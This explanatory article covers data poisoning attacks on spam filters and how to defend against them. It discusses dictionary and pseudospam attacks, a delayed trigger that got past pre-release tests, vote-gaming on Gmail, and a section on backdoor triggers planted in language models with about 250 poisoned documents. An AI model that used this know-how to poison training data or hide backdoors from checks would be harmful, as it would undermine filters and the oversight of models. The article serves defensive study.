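They tested the method on images of handwritten digits rather than on mail. Each classifier had to distinguish two digits, such as 7 and 1, after training on 100 images. In the runs they show, a single attack image raised the error rate from 2–5 per cent to 15–20 per cent. A mislabelled image did significantly less damage without the search. In repeated runs with more attack images, the error rate rose steadily but varied a lot, and the researchers attributed this variation to the small data sets.

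One image among 101 is an attack fraction of about 1 per cent, the same as in the main Berkeley results. But the training sets were tiny, and the attacker knew every image in them. Biggio and colleagues call such complete knowledge generally unrealistic, though they suggest an attacker could use similar data instead.

They also point out two obstacles to using the method on spam filters. The attacker has to choose the label of the attack example, but a spam filter gets its labels from its users. An attacker who wants to block legitimate mail can probably get the spam label by adding an obvious advertisement, as in the Berkeley attacks, but the advertisement changes the example and may make it less effective.

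The other obstacle is turning the search result back into an email. The search may return a word count of 1.3, but a message can only contain a word a whole number of times. Images don't have this problem because any set of pixel values is a valid image. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021) describes the same difficulty with security software in general. An attacker can make a pixel slightly darker but can't slightly change a command that a program gives to the operating system. Word counts are easier to handle than commands because an attacker can round them to whole numbers, though the rounded message may do less harm.

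### Flipping chosen messages in a small spam filter

Ma, Xie and colleagues (2019) did use email data in *Explaining Vulnerabilities to Adversarial Machine Learning through Visual Analytics*. They built a graphical tool for examining how poisoning affects a classifier and demonstrated it on 400 messages, 243 legitimate and 157 spam. The data described each message by 57 numbers, such as the frequencies of particular words. The filter used logistic regression, another kind of linear classifier.

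Their attack aims to change how the filter classifies one chosen message. The attacker finds the most similar message in the opposite class and calculates the point halfway between the two. If the filter puts this point in the class the attacker wants, the attacker adds it to the training data with that label. Otherwise, the attacker tries a point closer to the similar message. The filter retrains after each addition, and its boundary moves towards the chosen message until the classification changes.

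The attack aimed to let spam through, so the added messages were labeled as legitimate. In this respect it was the opposite of the Berkeley attacks, and a spammer would find those labels harder to get. The attacker also knew everything about the filter.

Changing the classification of one spam message took 51 added messages, and changing that of another took 29. These are 12.75 and 7.25 per cent of the original 400 messages, or attack fractions of about 11 and 7 per cent. The Berkeley attacks needed much smaller fractions, but the comparison is unfair for several reasons. The researchers chose these two targets because attacking them let a lot of other spam through, not because they were easy to attack. Both targets were in the training data with their correct labels, which worked against the attack, whereas the Berkeley targets were future messages. Each message in this experiment was represented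 by only 57 numbers, so the attacker had no rare names to poison.

The attack was also fairly imprecise. Adding 51 messages raised the number of missed spam messages from 16 to 30, and the filter's verdict on more than 20 messages besides the target changed from spam to legitimate. Most of these had already been close to the decision boundary. In a similar test on handwritten digits, Ma and colleagues used 14 additions to change the verdict on one image without affecting any others. The two digits formed clearly separate groups, while the spam and legitimate mail overlapped heavily. A filter that describes messages this crudely may therefore be hard to attack without affecting other mail, which gives the defender a better chance of noticing.

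### Kaspersky's attack on its own neural network

Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* reports a test on DeepQuarantine, a neural network that was part of a commercial product. The network holds back suspicious messages while Kaspersky's other systems and staff look for new signs of spam. The filter then scans each message again and either blocks or delivers it.

DeepQuarantine uses only a few technical headers, which differ between mail programs and may show that a message is not from its supposed sender. A dictionary attack on the message body would therefore have no direct effect on it. Anyone attacking DeepQuarantine has to imitate these headers, but the Berkeley attacker couldn't choose headers.

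DeepQuarantine's network is trained on labels from the wider spam filter. The simulated attacker wanted DeepQuarantine to hold back all mail from a rival company. This requires sending spam with headers that resemble the company's and content so obviously spam that the filter will label it correctly. From these correct labels, the network learns to associate the company's headers with spam. This is a focused attack on a whole class of messages.

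The researchers added simulated headers of this kind directly to the training data instead of sending real mail. Once the poison made up more than about 5 per cent of the data, the network gave the company's real messages high spam scores. A training set might contain more than 100 million messages, so an attacker might have to send more than 5 million, which Securelist thinks monitoring systems would probably notice. A defender can also limit how much of the training data comes from any small group of senders, although an attacker could spread the mail across a network of hijacked computers.

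A second version needed only 0.1 per cent of the training set, or about 100,000 of 100 million messages. Its imitation headers also contained a marker, the date on which Kaspersky would release the new model. The company's real messages would carry the same date on that day, so the network would quarantine them.

The marker, a future date, probably made the attack easier because no legitimate message in the training data could carry it yet, whereas the company's usual headers also appear in legitimate mail, from which the network learns that they are harmless. For the same reason, the name of a new rival is easier to poison in SpamBayes than that of an established one.

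Adding more marked messages made the attack less precise. At 1 per cent, the network relied mostly on the date and quarantined more mail from other companies whose headers had dates in the same place.

The attack directly causes only a delay, since DeepQuarantine is just one component of the filter. The filter delivers quarantined messages after the second scan unless they match a new spam rule. A delay could still be serious for a bid with a deadline. The attack spam might also lead Kaspersky to create a rule that matches the rival's headers, and the filter would then block the rival's mail completely.

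### Why the usual tests missed the attack

Precision and recall, which Kaspersky checked before releasing a model, barely changed in these experiments, partly because a single company sends only a small part of all mail. Suppose a model quarantines 40,000 test messages and 39,600 of them are spam, so its precision is 99.0 per cent. If it also quarantines 50 legitimate messages from the targeted company, its precision falls only to 98.9 per cent.

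The test data were also poisoned in the same proportion as the training data, as they would be if Kaspersky drew both from the same mail. Quarantining the imitation messages counted as correct, so a model that had learned exactly what the attacker wanted could do well on the test.

The researchers next tried standard statistical tests to compare the scores from the old and new models. With a lot of data, the tests found significant differences even between two models trained on clean mail. With less data, they often found no difference, because the sample might not contain any mail from the targeted company.

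They then developed a test based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to move to match another. For scores between 0 and 1, a common form of it is

W = ∫ |F_old(t) − F_new(t)| dt

where F_old(t) and F_new(t) are the shares of legitimate messages that the two models score at or below t, and the integral runs from 0 to 1. If 50 out of 10,000 legitimate messages rise from a score of 0.05 to 0.95 and the others stay the same, W is 0.005 × 0.9, or 0.0045.

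Models change a little at every retraining, so the defender has to know how large a distance between the old and new models is normal. The researchers estimated this by repeatedly sampling the predictions of models trained on clean mail from different periods. If the distance is significantly larger than usual, the defender should investigate before releasing the new model.

This test produced no false alarms on normal models and detected the poisoned ones, except in a delayed version of the attack. It would be much less useful for protecting a single message. If the score of one bid among the 10,000 legitimate messages rises from 0.05 to 0.95, W increases by only 0.00009, which would probably be indistinguishable from normal variation.

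In the delayed version, the marker was a date one year after the model's release. No current mail contained that date, so the poisoned model scored the test messages normally. Releasing the model to a small group of customers first would not have revealed the poisoning either. Securelist recommends searching the training data for possible markers and testing how well the model resists such attacks.

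The delayed attack may be harder to carry out than to hide. The experiment showed that the model behaved normally at release, but it did not show that the model would quarantine the company's mail a year later. Kaspersky might well have replaced the model by then, in which case the attack would work only if the newer training data still contained the poison or the attacker had sent more.

### Filters based on language models

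Some newer filters use transformers, neural networks that process each word in the context of the words around it. Developers train transformers such as BERT and GPT-2 on large amounts of general text and can then fine-tune them, or train them further, on labelled mail.

Such a filter might learn from a dictionary attack that long lists of unrelated words are spam, without treating the same words as suspicious in normal sentences. It might also read very little of the list. The BERT and GPT-2 filters in Tang and Li (2025), *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, used at most 32 tokens of each message, so they would ignore nearly all of a 90,000-word message. A focused attacker, however, could put the most important words first.

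These are predictions, and recent experiments don't settle them. Tang and Li report a test of "data poisoning", but they trained a filter on one collection of messages and tested it on another, which measures how well the filter handles unfamiliar mail. No attacker had added anything to the training data. Their other attack added words to spam to get it past a filter that was already trained.

*A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) tested attacks on six neural filters, including a transformer and a compact version of BERT. The attacks all tried to evade a trained filter, either by changing a message's characters, words or sentences or by using paragraphs written by AI. A search found no experiments from 2025 or 2026 that add attack mail to the training data of a transformer or language-model filter, though some may exist.

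### The number of poisoned examples or their share

Language models train on so much text that even a small share of it would be a huge amount for an attacker to write. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share. Models of every size tested produced gibberish after a trigger phrase when their training data included 250 poisoned documents, although the largest had over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. The pattern was similar in fine-tuning. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that gibberish is a simple goal and that the models were much smaller than the leading ones. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that clean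 data can even strengthen an attack. When an image classifier was trained on digits with a white patch and the wrong label, adding clean digits raised its error rate on other patched digits from 10 to 61 per cent. In one of the paper's language-model experiments, however, the attack needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. None of these studies used mail, but the SpamBayes formulas suggest that either the number or the share can matter, depending on the word. A few attack messages can poison a word the filter has not seen before, however large the training set is. For a word that occurs in one legitimate message in a thousand and no spam, 101 attack messages raise the score to 0.95 in a training set of 10,000, but only to 0.17 in a set of a million. A trigger phrase is like an unseen word, so the finding about 250 documents is more relevant to focused attacks that use new names than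 to dictionary attacks.

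## Have real mail services been poisoned?

Spammers have tried to poison the filters of large web mail services. In the reported cases they used false labels, taking control of many accounts and voting "not spam" on their own mail. Dictionary and focused attacks need no false labels, because the victim correctly labels the attack mail as spam. The evidence that anyone has used these two attacks is much weaker.

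### Sightings of dictionary attacks

In April 2008, four years after he and his co-authors published the method, Mason told the SpamBayes mailing list that he had not seen spammers use such attacks. He had worked for a company that sold spam filters, so he was better placed than most people to notice them. But his message was informal and gave only his own impression, not the results of a survey of spam.

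The 2004 attack would also have been hard to recognise, because an advertisement padded with a hundred common words looks the same whether the spammer wants to evade the filter or poison it. The Berkeley version, with tens of thousands of words per message, would have been obvious, but its inventors had only just published it.

In his 2010 thesis, Nelson reproduced four real emails that he found "suspiciously similar to dictionary or focused attacks". Three contained many different rare words, and he thought that training on them would probably make a filter treat those words as evidence of spam. The fourth had fewer rare words and more repetition. He suggested that the repetition might be a way around rules, such as one in SpamAssassin, that catch messages with too many different words.

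None of the four emails contained an advertisement or any other payload. This counts against evasion as the motive, because there was nothing to get past the filter. But four emails are too few to establish the motive. A spammer's program might have failed to insert the advertisement, or the sender might have been checking which addresses accepted mail.

A year later Huang and colleagues wrote that known attacks on working filters tended to be attempts at evasion. Nelson was a co-author, so he evidently didn't regard the four emails as proof of poisoning.

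### Why spammers may not have bothered

A spammer who evades the filter can make a sale the same day, but one who uses a dictionary attack has to wait until the filter has retrained, the user has lost enough mail to give up on it, and another advertisement has arrived. Until the user gives up, the spammer is worse off, because a poisoned filter catches more spam. If the user does give up, rival spammers benefit just as much as the attacker. This is a weaker form of the prisoner's dilemma that Stern and colleagues described.

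Message size is less of an obstacle than it seems, at least against a small target. An attacker needs 101 messages to poison an office filter trained on 10,000 messages, and at about 720 kilobytes each, they total only 73 megabytes. But the office may give a spammer just a few dozen people to advertise to.

A large web mail service has far more readers and training data. In *Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick*, Attenberg, Weinberger and colleagues (2009) wrote that services such as Yahoo Mail and Gmail have many millions of emails per day available as data. For dictionary messages to make up 1 per cent of a training set with 10 million other messages, an attacker would have to send about 101,000 of them, or 73 gigabytes. A network of hijacked computers could send that much, but a simple limit on message length would stop the attack.

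The delayed and shared benefit is probably the more important reason, because an attacker can shorten the messages or spread them over many senders but still has to wait for users to stop using their filters.

### The pseudospam attack

The Berkeley group also designed a poisoning attack that helps the spammer more directly, by getting spam into the victim's inbox. *Misleading Learners* presents it as a third attack, and Nelson's thesis calls it the pseudospam attack. The attacker first sends messages that share words or other tokens with a planned advertisement but end up in the training data labeled as ham. The filter then learns to treat those tokens as evidence of legitimate mail.

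With the SpamBayes thresholds, a filter that trains on its own labels will label a message ham only if the message scores 0.15 or less. If people label every message instead, the message has to look harmless to them, as the watch seller's rearranged text does in the example by Barreno and colleagues.

Too few spam reports may be enough to poison a large mail service's filter. In *The War Against Spam*, an account of Google's defences against email abuse, Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen explain that users label only the filter's mistakes, and many rarely or never do even that. The service therefore has to choose its own examples of correctly delivered mail. If fewer than half the recipients report a new kind of spam and the service assumes that all unreported mail is legitimate, most copies will enter the training data as ham. To reduce such problems, Google used several rules of thumb when sampling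 its training mail.

In SpamBayes, the effect on token scores mirrors that of a dictionary attack. The next table uses the same training set of 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages and adds 101 attack messages labelled as ham.

| Ham messages with the word | Spam messages with the word | Token score before | Token score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 5 | 0.96 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.91 | 0.33 |
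| 50 | 500 | 0.91 | 0.77 |

Before the attack, an advertisement with ten words like the one in the second row and ten like the one in the last row would score almost 1. After the attack, it would score 0.07, and the filter would deliver it as ham. New brand names, like the one in the first row, are the easiest words to poison.

Barreno and colleagues point out that the attack only works if the filter retrains on the attack messages before the advertising campaign starts, and that the scores of words that strongly indicate spam, such as "Viagra", may be hard to change. In the last row of the table, "Viagra" has occurred in so much spam that its score stays well above 0.5 even after 101 legitimate-looking messages. The attack is easier for a spammer who can choose among many versions of an advertisement, because only one of them has to get through.

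Once the advertisement reaches inboxes, recipients can report it, and each report adds to the spam counts of its words. About 100 reports would bring the brand name in the first row back to 0.5. A single user would have to receive and report all 100 advertisements, but the users of a shared filter might together send that many reports within minutes. The attack therefore gives a spammer only a short advantage on a large service, unless something also counteracts the reports.

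Nelson tested the attack on an inbox of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, with increasing numbers of attack messages. He measured how many of the attacker's later messages the filter classified as ham or unsure.

He also measured the effect on ordinary spam and found, to his surprise, that the filter misclassified more of it. He describes the attack messages in this test as labelled spam in one place and ham in another. Under the SpamBayes formulas, either label could have this effect. Attack messages labelled as ham lower the scores of any tokens they share with ordinary spam. Those labelled as spam lower the scores of tokens they don't contain, because those tokens then appear in a smaller share of the training spam, as in Graham-Cumming's test with one-word spams.

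### Voting for one's own spam

On a web mail service, a spammer can skip the harmless-looking messages. Anyone with an account can report spam or mark mail in the spam folder as legitimate, so an attacker with many accounts can send the real advertisement to all of them and mark it as "not spam" in each.

These votes can affect more than word scores. According to Taylor and colleagues, Google tracked how much spam and legitimate mail came from each source, such as a domain or a sending computer's IP address, using automatic classification and users' clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam". Google used these statistics to give each source a reputation score, and immediately labelled mail from sources with a very low score as spam. It also used users' reports as training data for its filtering rules.

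False votes can be effective because few recipients cast honest ones. Suppose a service scored each source by the share of its votes that were "not spam". A spammer sends a million messages from one address, and 1,000 recipients report them as spam. If the spammer then casts 1,000 false "not spam" votes, the address's score rises from 0 to 50 per cent.

Honest "not spam" votes are especially rare because, as Taylor and colleagues note, many users hardly ever look in their spam folders. But the service can't ignore these votes, since they are one of the few ways it can discover that it has blocked legitimate mail.

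Accounts are also easy to obtain. Taylor and colleagues report that spammers used programs to create thousands of accounts, although each one required solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out. The spammers got people to solve the puzzles, some for pay and others without knowing what they were helping with. They wanted the accounts for sending spam, but such accounts could also be used to vote.

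### A million suspicious accounts

In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) studied false votes in four months of data from a large web mail provider. They found that spammers were using bots to control compromised accounts and vote "not spam" on incoming spam, which the researchers called a vote gaming attack. The votes got spam labelled as legitimate, so the spammers' IP addresses could keep sending for longer.

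The researchers used clustering, which groups similar items, to look for the accounts. Ramachandran (2011) explains in his dissertation, *Mitigating spam using network-level features*, that coordination is useful evidence because the computers in a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, can't act independently.

An honest user might mark a shop's newsletter as not spam one week and a friend's message the next. If 500 accounts all mark mail from the same twenty unfamiliar addresses as not spam, the same person or group probably controls the accounts, even if no single vote looks odd. A spammer could make the accounts vote on different mail, but each sender would then get fewer false votes.

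The method found 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts. The researchers judged it nearly ten times as effective as existing clustering methods, which targeted bots that send spam from compromised accounts. An account used mainly for voting would send little spam for those methods to detect.

They put the false positive rate at 0.17 per cent. If the term has its usual meaning, the method wrongly flags about 1,700 of every million honest accounts it examines. Ignoring those users' votes would hardly affect them, but closing their accounts would be a serious mistake. A provider can therefore ignore an account's votes on weaker evidence than it would need to close the account.

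This is the most detailed evidence of poisoning at a real mail service, though outsiders can't easily check it against a provider's private voting records. The 1.1 million figure is an estimate of the number of attacking accounts, because it counts accounts that were "potentially compromised".

### Four attempts on Gmail

Bursztein (2018), who worked at Google, described similar attacks on Gmail in *Attacks against machine learning*. He wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead the filter by reporting massive amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large-scale attempts of this kind between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

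This is an operator's own account, and no independent investigation backs it up. Bursztein doesn't say how many votes or accounts each attempt involved, or how much spam got through as a result. He calls them attempts, so his account shows that attackers tried to poison Gmail's training data, but not that they succeeded. Google has good reason to withhold details that would help the next attacker, but the claim is hard to assess without them.

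The two accounts support each other to some extent, because they describe the same tactic about seven years apart and neither presents it as an isolated incident. They also help to explain the lack of dictionary attacks, since they show that spammers were willing to organise large numbers of mail accounts to corrupt a filter's training data when this directly helped their own mail.

### Limiting each account's influence

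Bursztein recommends that no small group of users or IP addresses account for a large share of the training data. A service can limit how many examples it accepts from each user, or give each further report from the same user less weight.

Suppose 20,000 honest users each report a campaign once, while a spammer's accounts each cast 200 votes for it. The table compares three ways of counting the votes. In the third row, an account's first vote counts in full, its second as half a vote, its third as a third of a vote, and so on.

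| Spammer's accounts | How votes count | Honest "spam" votes | False "not spam" votes | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | All in full | 20,000 | 200,000 | 91% |
| 1,000 | At most 5 per account | 20,000 | 5,000 | 20% |
| 1,000 | Decreasing weight | 20,000 | 5,878 | 23% |
| 100,000 | At most 5 per account | 20,000 | 500,000 | 96% |

Rate limits work well against a spammer with few accounts but do little against one with 100,000. Ramachandran and colleagues found over a million suspicious accounts at a single provider. Limits also increase the demand for accounts. Bursztein blames the industry's widespread use of rate limits for the rise of black markets that sell accounts and IP addresses.

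A service could also weight votes by the reporter's reputation. For example, it could count each vote from a new account as a tenth of a vote until the account has a record of accurate reports. In the last row of the table, this would reduce the false votes from 500,000 to 50,000, which is still more than the honest votes.

Reputation would help less if the accounts were stolen, because a hijacked account may have years of honest use behind it. A patient spammer could also build a good record by voting correctly on other people's spam. The service also needs an independent way to tell which past reports were accurate, because if it checks them against the majority of votes, a spammer who controls the majority will appear reliable.

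Bursztein advises services to check whether feedback is authentic and to combine it with other signals before penalising anyone. Gmail combines a reputation system, a large linear classifier, a neural network and other methods, so an attacker who corrupts one component may still fail to get spam delivered.

He also recommends comparing each new classifier with the old one on the same traffic, and testing it on a "golden dataset" of known attacks and normal content before release. Kaspersky's researchers used similar checks in the DeepQuarantine experiment. A golden dataset is unlikely to reveal false votes for a new campaign that is unlike anything in the dataset.

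Keeping spam scores secret also helps protect a filter from poisoning. Taylor and colleagues considered sorting each user's spam folder by how spammy the messages looked, to encourage users to find and report lost legitimate mail. But spammers regularly test whether their messages get delivered, and the order would show them how close each version came to reaching the inbox. An attacker could use the same information to check whether false votes were working.

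### A personal filter for every user

Attenberg and colleagues proposed limiting the damage from malicious users by giving everyone a partly personal filter. It treats every word in a message as two features, the word itself and the word joined to the recipient's user name. Each has its own weight, and the filter adds up all the weights:

score = Σ (w₀(word) + w_u(word))

Here w₀ is a weight shared by all users, and w_u is the personal weight for user u. If most people dislike mail about poker but one user wants it, the shared weight for "poker" can indicate spam while that user's personal weight cancels it out. In the same way, a malicious user's votes can partly change that user's personal weights instead of the shared ones, which reduces their effect on everyone else.

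Storing separate weights for every user would take too much memory. The researchers tested the method on 3.2 million emails from 400,000 users, with 40 million different tokens, which gives 16 trillion possible user-token pairs. They used a hash function to assign each pair to one of a fixed number of slots, and pairs in the same slot share a weight.

With about 4 million slots, the personalised filter left 30 per cent less spam in inboxes than a fully shared one when both misclassified 1 per cent of legitimate mail. Even users who had labelled few or no messages benefited when there were enough slots. Attenberg and colleagues attributed this mainly to honest disagreement among users over newsletters and business mail, but added that spammers might have planted false labels in the data.

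They tested this protection directly with 75,419 messages from the 2007 TREC collection, giving random labels to the mail of 0, 20 or 40 per cent of the users. These labels harmed both filters, but with enough slots the personalised filter clearly did better than the shared one.

The researchers considered random labels a harder test than consistently wrong ones, because a personal filter can learn to reverse the labels of a user who is always wrong. That holds for the user's own mail, but in the shared weights random errors partly cancel out, while votes for a single spam campaign all shift the weights in the same direction.

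The method should also be weaker against many accounts than against a few very active ones. In this training, each vote adjusts a word's shared and personal weights by the same amount. If 1,000 accounts vote once each, the shared weight can change as many as 1,000 times while each personal weight changes only once, so the personal weights absorb very little of the attack. The test with random labels doesn't measure coordinated voting like this.

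### Would anyone notice a focused attack?

False reports can also harm legitimate senders. Bursztein calls this feedback weaponization and writes that Google had seen it in practice. In one of his examples, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in 2017. In another, a post on a black market discussed how to "use Google" to take out a competitor.

Neither example involves email, but the attacker in the second has the same motive as the contractor who wants to block a rival's bid. On a web mail service, an attacker could sign up for a competitor's newsletter with many accounts and report it as spam from each one. This would again depend on false labels, which a focused attack on a filter like SpamBayes would not need. Apart from Nelson's four ambiguous emails, none of these examples shows a focused attack of that kind in use.

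The victims of a successful focused attack would have very little to report. The customer isn't expecting that particular bid, so when it doesn't appear, it looks as if the rival decided not to compete. The rival assumes the customer read the bid and chose someone else. The attack messages look like ordinary spam, and the customer has probably deleted them by the time the bid arrives.

Even a customer who found the bid in the unsure folder would have little reason to suspect an attack. In the 2010 Berkeley tests, SpamBayes marked 2.5 per cent of legitimate mail as unsure without any poisoning. When the attacker could guess 30 per cent of a target email's tokens, it marked 65 per cent of the targets as unsure. At those rates, if one bid in 10,000 were attacked this way, a bid in the unsure folder would be nearly 400 times as likely to be there by accident as because of an attack.

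A bid in the spam folder would be more suspicious, because the clean filter sent almost no legitimate mail there. The filter's stored counts might also show that the rival's name had appeared in a hundred spam messages and hardly any ham. But someone would have to find the bid, doubt the usual explanation and look up the name.

Barreno and colleagues warn that undetected failures of a learning system can be riskier than failures that make users lose confidence in it. Undetected failures also leave no reports for researchers to find. A dictionary attack succeeds only if its victims notice missing mail, so the lack of confirmed cases is some evidence that such attacks are rare, though many victims might blame a bad filter. The lack of confirmed focused attacks is much weaker evidence of rarity, because a focused attack works best when nobody notices it.
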